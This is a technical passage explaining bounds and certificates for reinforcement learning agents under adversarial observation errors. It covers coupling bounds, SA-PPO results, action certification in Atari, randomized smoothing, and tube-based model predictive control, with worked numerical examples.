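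The two parts add up to 2τ·Rmax/(1 − γ)², slightly more than Zhang and colleagues' result. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) traced the difference to a factor of 1/(1 − γ) missing from the first part of Zhang and colleagues' derivation. At γ = 0.99, the correction raises α only from 19,802·Rmax to 20,000·Rmax.

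At smaller discount factors, the original theorem can fail noticeably. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a fatal action, and −1 on that step and every later one. Undisturbed, it never takes the fatal action, but at each step an adversary can show it an observation that makes it take that action with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the return falls from 2 to about 1.27. This loss of about 0.73 exceeds the original limit of 0.6 but not the corrected limit of 0.8.

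### A bound that never exceeds the largest possible loss

At γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 Rmax and 100 Rmax, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 Rmax. The bound exceeds this when τ is above about 0.01, so it is uninformative if an attack can change the probability of some action by more than about one percentage point.

We can derive a bound without this defect by running the attacked and undisturbed policies side by side from the same state. If two action distributions are a distance τ apart, we can use a coupling to draw one action from each so that the two actions are equal with probability 1 − τ. We also use the same random draws for the environment in both runs, so the runs stay in the same state until their actions first differ.

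Counting steps from 0, the probability that the runs have chosen different actions by step t is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^(t+1). After the first difference, each step costs at most 2·Rmax. Summing the discounted losses gives

lost return ≤ 2·Rmax·τ / ((1 − γ)·(1 − γ(1 − τ)))

When τ is 1, this equals the largest possible loss, 2·Rmax/(1 − γ). The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99, in multiples of Rmax.

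| Distance τ | Theorem 5 | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 183 |
| 1 | 19,802 | 200 |

If all rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, both columns can be halved. Subtracting Rmax/2 from every reward shifts all returns equally, so it doesn't change the loss, but it halves the largest absolute reward.

The coupling bound also holds when the adversary's choices depend on the past, because the argument only requires that the action distribution shift by at most τ at each step. No smaller bound that depends only on τ, γ and Rmax is possible, because the agent with the fatal action loses exactly the amount the bound allows.

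Like the earlier bound for imitating an expert with discrete actions, this one has no Lipschitz constant or loop factor. But it assumes the agent never recovers from a wrong action, even one it could correct in one step.

### Actions that are close but never equal

As in imitation learning, this argument fails for deterministic policies with continuous actions, because any change in the action makes the total variation distance 1. The coupling bound then equals the largest possible loss, and the bound in Theorem 5 is about 100 times as large.

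To apply their theorem to DDPG, an algorithm that trains deterministic policies, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every action. The two action distributions now overlap. If the actions before adding noise are a distance d apart, the exact total variation distance is

2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For small d this is about 0.40·d/σ, but Theorem 6 of the paper gives 0.80·d/σ. The proof of Theorem 6 integrates the absolute difference between the two densities without halving it. The result can be as large as 2, which is impossible for a difference between probabilities. The proof of Theorem 5 does include the half, so the two theorems use different definitions of the distance.

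The mistake is harmless because overstating the distance only makes the guarantee more cautious than necessary. It doesn't affect training either, since the constant only multiplies a penalty whose weight the researchers tune. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses a constant that agrees with the exact formula.

With the correct constant, the guarantee is still weak. Suppose the action noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 and an attack can move the action by d = 0.01. The distance between the action distributions is then 0.040, and at γ = 0.99 the coupling bound is 161 out of a possible 200. Keeping the bound below 20 requires d to be less than 0.28 per cent of σ. For d = 0.01, σ would have to be about 3.6, while many simulated robots accept actions only between −1 and 1. The bound also covers only the extra loss from the attack, not the return the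 agent loses by acting so randomly.

### A bound from a Lipschitz value function

A small change in the action often has little effect on the return. Let Q(x, u) be the expected discounted return from taking action u in state x and following the reference policy afterwards. Suppose changing the action by a distance d changes Q by at most Lq·d in every state.

A formula that Kakade and Langford published in 2002, and that Andam and colleagues restate, expresses the difference between two policies' returns as a sum over steps:

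return of π′ − return of π = Σ γ^t · E[Q(x′(t), u′(t)) − V(x′(t))]

Here x′ and u′ come from the run of the disturbed policy π′, E is the expected value, and V(x) is the return of the reference policy π from state x. Each term is the cost of one deviation if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. For a deterministic reference policy, V(x) equals Q(x, π(x)). If no action deviation exceeds δ, each term is at most Lq·δ in size, so

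lost return ≤ Lq·δ/(1 − γ)

Unlike the total variation bound, this one shrinks in proportion to the action deviation. But it is useful only if Lq is finite, and that depends on the closed loop. Suppose the cost of each step is |x| and the loop factor is L. Changing one action by d changes the next state by at most Lu·d. Each later step multiplies this difference by L, while discounting multiplies its cost by γ. Adding up the costs gives

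Lq = Lu·(γ + γ²L + γ³L² + …) = γ·Lu/(1 − γL)

The series converges only if γL is below 1, so with γ = 0.99 the loop factor L must be below about 1.0101. In chaotic loops, the return is no longer guaranteed to be smooth once L reaches this threshold.

The table applies the formula to the toy plant's closed loop, with Lu = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. At these values δ/(1 − γ) is 1, so the bound on lost return equals Lq.

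| Loop factor | Bound on lost return |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong controller) | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 9.08 |
| 1 | 99 |
| 1.01 | 9,900 |
| 1.05 (weak controller) | none |

The bound is exact for this plant. A constant offset of 0.01 reduces the strong controller's return by 1.96. The weak controller's loss is infinite because the drift grows faster than discounting shrinks its penalty.

Bounding the cost of each step keeps the loss finite but does not make Q Lipschitz. In the earlier example with walls at −1 and 1, shrinking the starting-state shift tenfold reduced the loss by only about a third. The loss per unit of shift therefore became more than six times larger, and it keeps growing as the shift shrinks.

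The value-function bound and the coupling bound can be compared on the toy plant by capping the cost at 1 per step and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action. An offset of 0.01 then produces a total variation distance of 0.040 for either controller. The coupling bound on the loss is about 81 out of a possible 100 for both controllers, because it does not depend on how they correct errors. The value-function bound for the strong controller is 1.96.

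Kakade and Langford's formula also works with the two policies exchanged, which lets us measure the deviations on the undisturbed run if we use the disturbed policy's Q. Neither version gives a useful bound for the policy that copies a stabilising expert and still diverges. If we use the expert's Q, Lq is finite but the deviations grow with the drift. If we use the copy's Q, the deviations are small but the copy's loop factor of 1.25 makes Lq infinite. Simchowitz and colleagues note that their lower bound on imitation can also be interpreted in terms of the Lipschitz constants of Q-functions.

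### Training against the bound

Although Theorem 5 rarely gives a useful number, it suggests training the policy so that its actions change as little as possible within B(x). Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for such changes to three standard algorithms and call the results SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

For PPO, the penalty in each state is the largest squared change in the average action that an allowed observation can cause, scaled by the policy's noise. Ordinary gradient search cannot find this maximum if it starts at the true state, because the change has a minimum there, so its gradient is zero. One solution is to add noise to the search (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics). Another is to use a convex relaxation to compute a provable upper limit on how much the network's output can change.

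The table shows average rewards for ordinary PPO and for SA-PPO trained with the noisy search. The reward under attack comes from the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Under attack, SA-PPO lost 8 per cent of its reward on Humanoid but 60 per cent on Hopper. It scored higher than PPO even without an attack, so the penalty did not force a trade-off between robustness and normal performance here. Attacking the agent during training instead worked badly. When the researchers attacked half of the training steps, the Humanoid agent scored 234 even without an attack during testing.

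For DDPG, the researchers trained each method 11 times per task and reported the agent with the median reward under the strongest attack. On Ant, the noisy search raised the reward under attack from 142 to 2,007. On an inverted pendulum, the reward rose from 92 to 423 with the noisy search and to 1,000 with the convex relaxation, the same as without an attack. On Walker2d, the convex relaxation raised it from 790 to 1,986, less than half of the 4,540 that the same agent earned without an attack.

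These rewards were measured against particular attacks, and later attacks did more damage. Andam and colleagues tested newly trained PPO agents against 2,328 attackers per method and robot. Many of the attackers were reinforcement learning agents trained to reduce the victim's return. With the SA penalty alone, the Walker2d agent scored 6,129 without an attack and 401 under the most damaging type of attack. The training setup differed from the one in 2020, so this doesn't show that the original agents would have scored as low. With the same penalty, the HalfCheetah agent's score fell from 4,903 to 3,796, so the penalty's protection varies greatly between robots.

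### Tighter bounds from 2024 to 2026

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji et al., 2024) restates the theorem with the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, in place of the total variation distance, and uses this version for discrete actions. If no allowed observation changes the chosen action in any state, the lost return is zero. But the KL divergence between two different deterministic choices is infinite, so a single state where the action can change makes the bound infinite.

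Andam and colleagues reduce this dependence on the worst state by replacing the largest distance with the average distance over the states that the undisturbed policy visits, weighted by discounting. If an attack can change a discrete action in 0.1 per cent of these visits, the largest distance is 1. At γ = 0.99, the coupling bound then allows the full loss of 200·Rmax, while the averaged bound allows only 20·Rmax.

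Coupling also gives the averaged bound. The probability that the actions first differ at step k is at most the average distance at that step, and the loss from then on is at most 2·Rmax·γ^k/(1 − γ). Summing the product of these two bounds over k gives the corrected constant, 2·Rmax/(1 − γ)², times the average distance.

Andam and colleagues also prove a bound that contains the advantage A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

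lost return ≤ −(average advantage of the attacked actions)/(1 − γ) + [2γ·max|A|/(1 − γ)²]·(average distance)

Both averages are over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. If no single action can change the return by more than 0.1·Rmax, then at γ = 0.99 and an average distance of 0.040 the bound is about 80·Rmax, half the 161·Rmax from coupling. It is tighter because it uses the agent's ability to recover from any single wrong action, which the coupling bound does not. In a loop that amplifies errors, the largest advantage may be far greater than Rmax, and this bound is then looser than the coupling bound.

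The penalty from 2020 is also the last term of this bound and of a similar one for WocaR-RL, a method that favours actions with a good worst-case outcome. Andam and colleagues argue that this explains why adding the penalty helps other methods. On Walker2d under the most damaging attack, WocaR-RL scored 185 without the penalty and 4,444 with it. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the bounds were small enough to guarantee anything for these agents.

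Pedley and colleagues start from an observation error of size ε. If L̃ is an upper limit on the policy network's Lipschitz constant, the average action moves by at most L̃·ε. For a Gaussian policy with the same standard deviation σ for every action, Theorem 5 then limits the lost return to

α·0.40·L̃·ε/σ

Their L̃ is a product of norms of the network's weight matrices. Pruning sets some weights to zero, which can never increase L̃, so it never worsens the bound. In experiments on three simulated robots, they report up to 25 per cent higher robustness while the agents kept at least 95 per cent of their normal performance.

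The theorem does not rule out that pruning can make a policy more sensitive. Consider a small linear network that computes an action from an observation y as 5y − 4y. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but L̃ is about 9.1 because the norms do not account for the cancellation. Pruning the −4 leaves 5y, which lowers L̃ to about 7.1 but raises the true constant to 5.

Pruning can also make a policy too insensitive to do its task, as a tight Lipschitz limit did in the vehicle-tracking example. Pedley and colleagues' bound on the total loss includes separate terms for the policy's original shortfall and the damage from pruning.

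### Return and unsafe states

A small loss of return does not guarantee that the agent stays out of unsafe states. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards, and it never falls when undisturbed. With γ = 0.99, falling at step 500 reduces the return of 100 by only 0.66. A proof that the loss is at most 0.66 therefore does not rule out an attack that makes the robot fall at step 500 every time. The proof does limit early falls. A fall within the first 100 steps reduces the return by at least 36, so its probability must be below 2 per cent.

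If the reward ignores a danger, the return does not measure it. An attack that sends a delivery robot on a short cut through a forbidden area may even raise its return. One remedy is to apply the same theorems to a separate signal that equals −1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, which bounds the extra discounted time the agent spends in them.

The coupling argument also shows that, over T steps, an attack can raise the probability of entering an unsafe state by at most 1 − (1 − τ)^T. For τ = 0.001, this is about 10 percentage points over 100 steps and 63 over 1,000. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, any change to the action makes τ equal to 1. The bound is then 1 and gives no information, so guaranteeing that the agent stays out of unsafe states requires a bound on the state drift.

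## What does a certificate on every action say about the states the agent reaches?

An action certificate proves, for a single observation, either that no allowed error in the observation changes the action or that no allowed error moves the action by more than a stated amount. Computing one requires only the policy network, whereas a bound on drift also requires the dynamics, so engineers can often compute a certificate for every step of an episode. In one special case, these certificates prove that the agent reaches exactly the states it would have reached without errors, but in most other cases they prove little about the states.

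### Certifying one action

A sensor with bounded error can return infinitely many readings for the same state, so testing readings one at a time can't cover them all. Certification methods instead bound the network's output over the whole set of readings at once. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts from the range of the input and computes lower and upper bounds on the output of each layer in turn.

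Suppose a small network receives an observation y, computes a = max(0, 2y) and b = max(0, y), and outputs a − b. If y lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then a lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and b between 0.9 and 1.1, so the method gives an output range of 0.7 to 1.3. The true range is 0.9 to 1.1, because the output equals y whenever y is positive. The computed range is three times too wide because the method pairs the largest a with the smallest b, although both depend on the same y.

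Convex relaxation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each layer with straight-line functions of the input. When z could be negative or positive, no single line matches max(0, z), because the function bends at 0. If z lies between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, z) is at least 0, at least z and at most (z + 1)/2, and the method treats every value between these lines as possible. The resulting range is usually still too wide, but it always contains the true one. In the 2020 paper on perturbed observations, Zhang and colleagues trained with a combination of the two methods that took only a few times as long as running the network once.

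For a policy with discrete actions, the network typically gives each action a value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The computer bounds how far each other action's value can rise above the chosen action's over all observations in B(x). If none can rise above it, the agent's choice in state x cannot change.

For continuous actions, almost any change in the observation changes the action a little, so the certificate bounds how much the action can change. It gives a number δ such that π(x̂) is within δ of π(x) for every x̂ in B(x).

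A failed attempt at a certificate does not show that the action can change, because the computed range may simply be too wide.

### When every action stays the same

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, and every state x(t) of an undisturbed run has a certificate that the agent's discrete action stays π(x(t)) for everything in B(x(t)), the set of observations an attacker can show in that state. An attacker now perturbs the observations in a second run from x(0). If the second run is in state x(t) at step t, the agent still takes the action π(x(t)), so the next state is x(t+1). By induction, both runs have the same states, actions and rewards.

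The drift is therefore zero at every step, even if the loop is chaotic, because there is never a difference for the loop to amplify. A run of 1,000 steps needs only 1,000 certificates, which together cover every possible sequence of allowed observation errors.

The proof covers only errors in the observations. A gust of wind or a worn motor moves the true state away from x(t), and the certificates do not apply to the new state. For example, a policy that always takes the action 0 on the toy plant has a perfect certificate because it ignores its observations, but any error in the true state still grows by a fifth at every step.

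The proof also covers only one starting state. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can check every random start. But if 50 randomly drawn test episodes are all fully certified, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 94 per cent of new episodes from the same distribution would be too. Randomness in the environment causes the same problem, because each sequence of random events produces its own run.

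### A few uncertified steps

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 steps have certificates, and the attacker can choose between two actions at each of the other ten. To find the worst outcome, we have to follow both actions each time, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. In general, n uncertified states with m possible actions each give mⁿ paths. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly print this as nᵐ, which would be 100 here.

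We get 1,024 paths only by assuming that every path has exactly ten uncertified steps. Once the attacker forces a different action, the agent enters states that the original run never visited. These states need new certificates, some of which may fail. If each state on every path had a 1 per cent chance of being uncertified, there would be about 21,000 paths on average after 1,000 steps, or about 10²¹ with a 5 per cent chance.

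A high share of certified actions also does not limit the damage the remaining actions can do. A single wrong steering action was usually enough to make Sun and colleagues' simulated racing car crash or lose control, so an episode with 99.9 per cent of its actions certified could still end in a crash.

Some states cannot be certified if the state varies continuously and the policy uses more than one action. The policy must switch actions at some boundary, and a small observation error can change the action in any state close enough to that boundary. A controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right spends much of its time near such a boundary.

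However, drift can stay small even when some actions have no certificate. Suppose the toy plant starts at 0 and receives the action −0.1 when the observation is positive and 0.1 otherwise, with observation errors of up to 0.01. No state within 0.01 of zero can have a certificate. From such a state, the attacker can push the plant at most 1.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.112 from zero. At that distance the agent can't mistake the sign, and its next action brings the state back to 0.034. The state therefore never moves more than 0.112 from zero, even though the attacker can change some of the actions.

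### Certification rates in Atari games

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of certified actions in four Atari games under attacks that could change every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. The table compares two versions of SA-DQN, which trains an agent to keep its chosen action under attack. One version searched for harmful observations during training, and the other used convex relaxation. The figures are average rewards over 50 episodes. None of the search-trained agents' actions could be certified.

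| Game | Search, no attack | Search, attacked | Relaxation, no attack | Relaxation, attacked | Relaxation, actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In Pong, the search-trained agent kept the maximum reward under attack with a certification rate of zero. The bounds on its network may have been too wide, its actions may have changed without harm, or the attack may have missed a harmful observation. The certification rate cannot distinguish these cases. An ordinary DQN agent also had a rate of zero, but under attack its score dropped from the highest possible to the lowest, −21.

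The relaxation-trained agent in RoadRunner lost no reward under attack either, although fewer than half of its actions had certificates. Attacks with 50 search steps instead of 10 did no more damage. But if every uncertified state allowed two actions, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁸ paths on average after 100 steps, so we can't rule out a damaging attack by checking every path.

In Pong and Freeway, the induction proof applies to the certified episodes, and no allowed attack can change the rewards in those episodes. In Freeway, this guarantee came with a lower score without an attack: 30 for the certified agent, compared with 34 for the ordinary agent.

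### When each action may move a little

With continuous actions, the induction fails at the first step. The attacker moves the first action by up to δ, so the next state is x′(1) instead of x(1). The certificate at x(1) covers readings that a sensor could return in x(1), but the agent is in x′(1).

A certificate for a larger set of observations helps only partly. If it covers every observation within distance r of x(1), it also covers the drifted state, as long as the drift and sensor error together stay below r. But it only proves that the action there stays close to π(x(1)), the action for the undisturbed run. A policy that satisfies this condition barely responds to drift, so the drift grows on a plant that multiplies differences by 1.2.

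The toy plant shows that an action certificate can be misleading. The sensor error is at most 0.1, and the policy is u = −k·y, where y is the observation and k is the gain. The error changes the action by at most 0.1k, so a lower gain always gives a smaller certified deviation. The certified deviation is 0.07 for the strong controller, which has a gain of 0.7, and 0.015 for the weak controller, which has a gain of 0.15. Both runs start at 0, and the table shows the largest possible drift for each.

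| Step | Drift, gain 0.7 | Drift, gain 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.140 | 0.189 |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.496 |
| 50 | 0.140 | 3.14 |
| 100 | 0.140 | 39.2 |

The weak controller drifts less for the first seven steps. After 100 steps it has drifted 280 times as far as the strong controller, although its certificate is more than four times as tight.

The next table shows other gains. The loop factor is 1.2 − k.

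| Gain | Certified action deviation | Loop factor | Largest drift after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 1.05 | 39.2 |
| 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.2 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.150 | −0.3 | 0.21 |

The smallest drift occurs at a gain of 1.2, where the certified action deviation is eight times that of the weak controller. As in the vehicle-tracking example, making a policy less sensitive to sensor errors also weakens its corrections, and the certificate does not measure this weakening.

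The robot experiments by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. The table shows SA-DDPG agents trained with convex relaxation. The certified limit is the average upper bound on how far an allowed observation error can move the action, where each action component lies between −1 and 1. The reward under attack comes from the strongest of five attacks.

| Task | Certified limit | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked |
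|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.050 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Walker2d | 0.169 | 4,540 | 1,986 |
| Ant | 0.181 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Reacher | 0.202 | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.787 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent on Hopper has the tightest certificate but loses more than 60 per cent of its reward, while the agent on the inverted pendulum has the loosest and loses none. The tasks and the allowed observation errors differ, so this comparison only illustrates the problem. Comparing two agents on the same task is more informative. On the inverted pendulum, the ordinary DDPG agent had a certified limit of 0.992, only about a quarter larger than the SA-DDPG agent's, but lost more than 90 per cent of its reward under attack.

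The PPO agents show a similar pattern. Their certificate limits the KL divergence between the action distributions with and without an attack. The limit was 3.5 for Humanoid, 0.12 for Hopper and 0.10 for Walker2d. Under the strongest attack, Humanoid kept 73 per cent of its reward, Walker2d 46 per cent and Hopper 33 per cent. Even a KL limit of 0.10 only limits the total variation distance to 0.22. At γ = 0.99, the coupling bound from the previous section then allows a loss of 193 out of a possible 200.

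Zhang and colleagues write that complex dynamics and rewards make it impossible to certify the reward for most reinforcement learning tasks. They leave the step from bounded actions to bounded rewards for future work.

### Searching every path an attacker could force

If the environment is deterministic and has few actions, a computer can follow every path that an attacker could force. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for certifying trained policies, bases this search on a different kind of action certificate. It replaces the value of each action with its average over many copies of the observation, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. This averaging, called randomized smoothing, limits how quickly the value can change with the observation, whatever the network's internal structure.

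Suppose q₁ and q₂ are the smoothed values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The chosen action cannot change if the observation error is smaller than

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius r is about 0.014. More noise raises the factor σ but usually brings the two values closer together, so the best σ depends on the game.

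The certificate applies to the smoothed policy, so the agent has to use that policy when it acts. It also holds only with high probability, because we estimate the averages from samples. Over a long episode, the chances of error add up. To be 95 per cent sure that 1,000 certificates are all correct, we need each to have at most a 0.00005 chance of being wrong, unless their errors are correlated in a way that allows a higher chance.

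The same formula gives a radius for the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on, so we can list every action that an attacker might cause with an error of size ε. CROP's tree search starts from the initial state, follows each listed action in a simulator and makes a new list in every state it reaches, so it also covers states that the original run never visited. The lowest return of any path is a lower bound on the return under attack.

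Suppose an episode has three steps, with radii of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04. If ε is below 0.02, there is only one path, and the guaranteed return equals the ordinary return. At 0.02, the second step splits into two branches. The new branch leads to a different state, which may have a radius of only 0.01, in which case the path splits again. The search repeats this for increasing values of ε and records the guaranteed return for each.

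Paths sometimes rejoin, for example when two different moves lead to the same game position. The computer stores its results, so it has to continue from such a state only once. If the paths rejoined this way after each of the ten uncertified choices in the earlier example, it would need to explore only a few extra steps instead of 1,024 complete paths. Paths are much less likely to rejoin when the state varies continuously.

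Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods in Pong, Freeway, a pole-balancing task and a driving simulation. In Freeway, the guaranteed return matched the return under an actual attack for a wide range of ε, so the bound was exact there. In Pong, the search gave a nonzero guarantee only for small errors and little smoothing. The certified radii in Pong also rose and fell regularly as the ball moved back and forth. Some methods had the same return under attack but very different guarantees.

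*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) certifies safety instead of return. Its algorithm, TASC, looks for the largest observation error that cannot drive the agent into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It assumes a known starting state, deterministic dynamics, and a simulator that can compute the next state for any state and action.

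TASC is designed for agents that use images or other complex sensor data. One network estimates the true state from the image, and a second chooses an action from this estimate. TASC first bounds how far the allowed image error can move the estimate. It then bounds the value of every action over this range of estimates and keeps the actions the attacker might cause. It checks safety using the simulator's true state, because safety is hard to define in terms of pixels.

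An agent can have many possible paths and still be safe, as long as every path avoids the unsafe states. But both searches need a finite list of actions. If an action can take any value within δ of the intended one, each step has infinitely many branches.

### Smoothing a whole episode

CROP's other method also works with continuous actions and random environments. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, and a simulator runs many episodes to estimate the distribution of the return without an attack. The noise over an episode of H steps forms one Gaussian vector. An attacker who changes each observation by at most ε shifts the mean of this vector by at most ε√H, so the distribution of the return cannot change much if this shift is small compared with σ.

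The method guarantees that the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

For example, let ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and H = 100. The shift is then one standard deviation, and p′ for the median is 16 per cent. Half of the attacked episodes therefore have a return at least as high as the 16th percentile of ordinary noisy episodes.

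This method ranks the two controllers of the toy plant correctly because it measures the closed loop itself. Suppose the return is the negative of the distance from zero at step 100. Without an attack, the noise gives the final state a standard deviation of 0.081 under the strong controller and 6.2 under the weak one. With an attack, the formula bounds the median distance from zero by 0.11 for the strong controller and 8.7 for the weak one.

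Wu and colleagues also derive a much looser bound on the average return. It subtracts 0.80·ε√H/σ times the full range of possible returns, which is 80 per cent of the range in the example above.

This reasoning assumes the attacker fixes all the perturbations in advance, but a real attacker could choose each one after seeing how the episode has gone. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's policy smoothing (2021) covers such attackers. As Li, Panda and Xiang explain in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the policy smoothing proof converts any such attacker into one that puts its whole perturbation budget into one coordinate of the first observation. The worst case is then a shift of a single Gaussian variable, so the formula still applies, with the total perturbation in place of ε√H.

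Li and colleagues certify a risk-sensitive return instead of the average:

(1/β)·ln E[exp(β·R)]

Here R is the return and β is a negative number. A more negative β gives more weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose an agent has a return of 100 in 99 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average return is 99, but with β = −0.1 its risk-sensitive return is 46.

Their method, which builds on Mu and colleagues (2024), first bounds how much an attack can change the probabilities of different episodes. It then finds the worst distribution of episodes within that bound. Finding that distribution reduces to an optimisation over two numbers, which a computer can solve using sampled episodes.

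The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that the first error affects everything after it, but in a particular system, an attack spread over several observations can do more damage. In the weak controller's loop, a single error of 0.1 in the first observation causes a drift of 1.9 after 100 steps. The most damaging spread-out attack with the same sum of squared errors causes a drift of 6.2. The guarantee still holds for a spread-out attack that the attacker fixes in advance, because such an attack shifts the long noise vector by the same distance as the single error.

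Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated moon landing, pole balancing and a machine-maintenance problem. Training the agents to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed return, especially against large perturbations, but too much risk aversion lowered it. In the maintenance problem, a moderately risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so it often makes the same decision even when its reading of the wear is wrong.

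Smoothing can also certify safety if we count an episode as a success when the agent avoids every unsafe state. Suppose the noisy agent succeeds in 99 per cent of episodes without an attack. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a success rate under attack of at least 91 per cent over 100 steps, but only 20 per cent over 1,000 steps.

This guarantee weakens as the horizon grows, even if the loop removes errors. Under the strong controller, the attack never moves the average state by more than 0.014, about a sixth of the standard deviation that the noise causes. The formula allows for a shift of one standard deviation over 100 steps and ten standard deviations over 10,000 steps, because it does not account for how quickly the loop removes old errors.

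## How can tubes and funnels bound the drift in advance?

A plan's tube is the region that the real state provably never leaves. A robot can leave room for drift before it starts to move by choosing a plan whose whole tube stays clear of every obstacle and limit. The tube's width depends on how quickly the closed loop removes old errors, which the smoothing formula leaves out, so the tube can stay equally narrow at every horizon.

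### A plan with a margin

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of actions, executes the first one, observes the new state and plans again. Mayne, Seron and Raković published a tube-based version for linear systems in 2005. The textbook *MPC book 2nd edition 4th printing*, by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, develops this version in four steps, which we can follow on the toy plant. Action deviations are at most 0.1, and both the state and the executed action must stay between −1 and 1.

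The computer first makes a nominal plan, which ignores the deviations. The planned states x̄ and planned actions ū satisfy x̄(t+1) = 1.2x̄(t) + ū(t).

The second step adds feedback that pulls the real state back towards the plan. With a gain of 0.7 and a deviation w, the executed action is

u = ū − 0.7(x − x̄) + w

Subtracting the plan from the real run gives the error e = x − x̄, which follows

e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t)

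The plan has dropped out of this equation, so the error has the same bounds whichever plan the computer chooses.

The third step is to find an invariant error set, meaning a set that the error cannot leave once inside. Here the set is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, because an error of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 and the next deviation adds at most 0.1. The tube at each time step is therefore the planned state plus or minus 0.2.

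The last step tightens the limits on the plan. The planned state has to stay within 0.8 so that the real state stays within 1. The feedback can use up to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the action range and the motor's deviation another 0.1, which leaves 0.76 for the planned action. If the limit applied only to the command, without the motor's deviation, the plan could use 0.86.

The table shows a plan that starts at 0.8 and goes to zero, with a deviation of +0.1 at every step.

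| Step | Planned state | Real state | Error | Planned action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.76 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | −0.0225 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 | −0.031 |

Because of the margin, this plan needs two steps to reach zero. A planner that ignored the deviations could use an action of −0.96 and get there in one.

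Without feedback, the error could exceed 1 after seven steps and reach 18.7 after 20, so no plan longer than seven steps would satisfy the limits. The size of the error set also depends on the gain. A gain of 0.3 gives a loop factor of 0.9 and an error set of ±1, so the planned state can only be zero. A gain of 1.2 halves the error set from ±0.2 to ±0.1.

In systems with several variables, the error set is an infinite sum of sets, one for each past disturbance, and is hard to compute exactly. Rawlings and colleagues add up the first N terms and then enlarge the result enough to cover the rest. Their example has a position and a velocity, disturbances of up to 0.1 in each, and limits of 1 on both variables and on the input. By our calculation, the exact error set would allow planned positions up to 0.45, so these small disturbances take up more than half the allowed range. With N = 3, the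 enlarged set is so big that no plan can meet the limits. With N = 4 the planned position can go up to 0.27, and with N = 5 up to 0.40.

The computer can also move the tube when it replans. In *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (2005), Raković and Mayne let it choose any new centre whose tube contains the real state. If the toy plant is at 0.15, for example, the new centre can be zero, and the whole action then comes from the feedback. A valid plan at one step guarantees a valid plan at the next, because the real state always lands in the tube around the next planned state. This takes only marginally more computation than ordinary MPC, since the computer works out the error set beforehand.

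### Tubes for nonlinear systems

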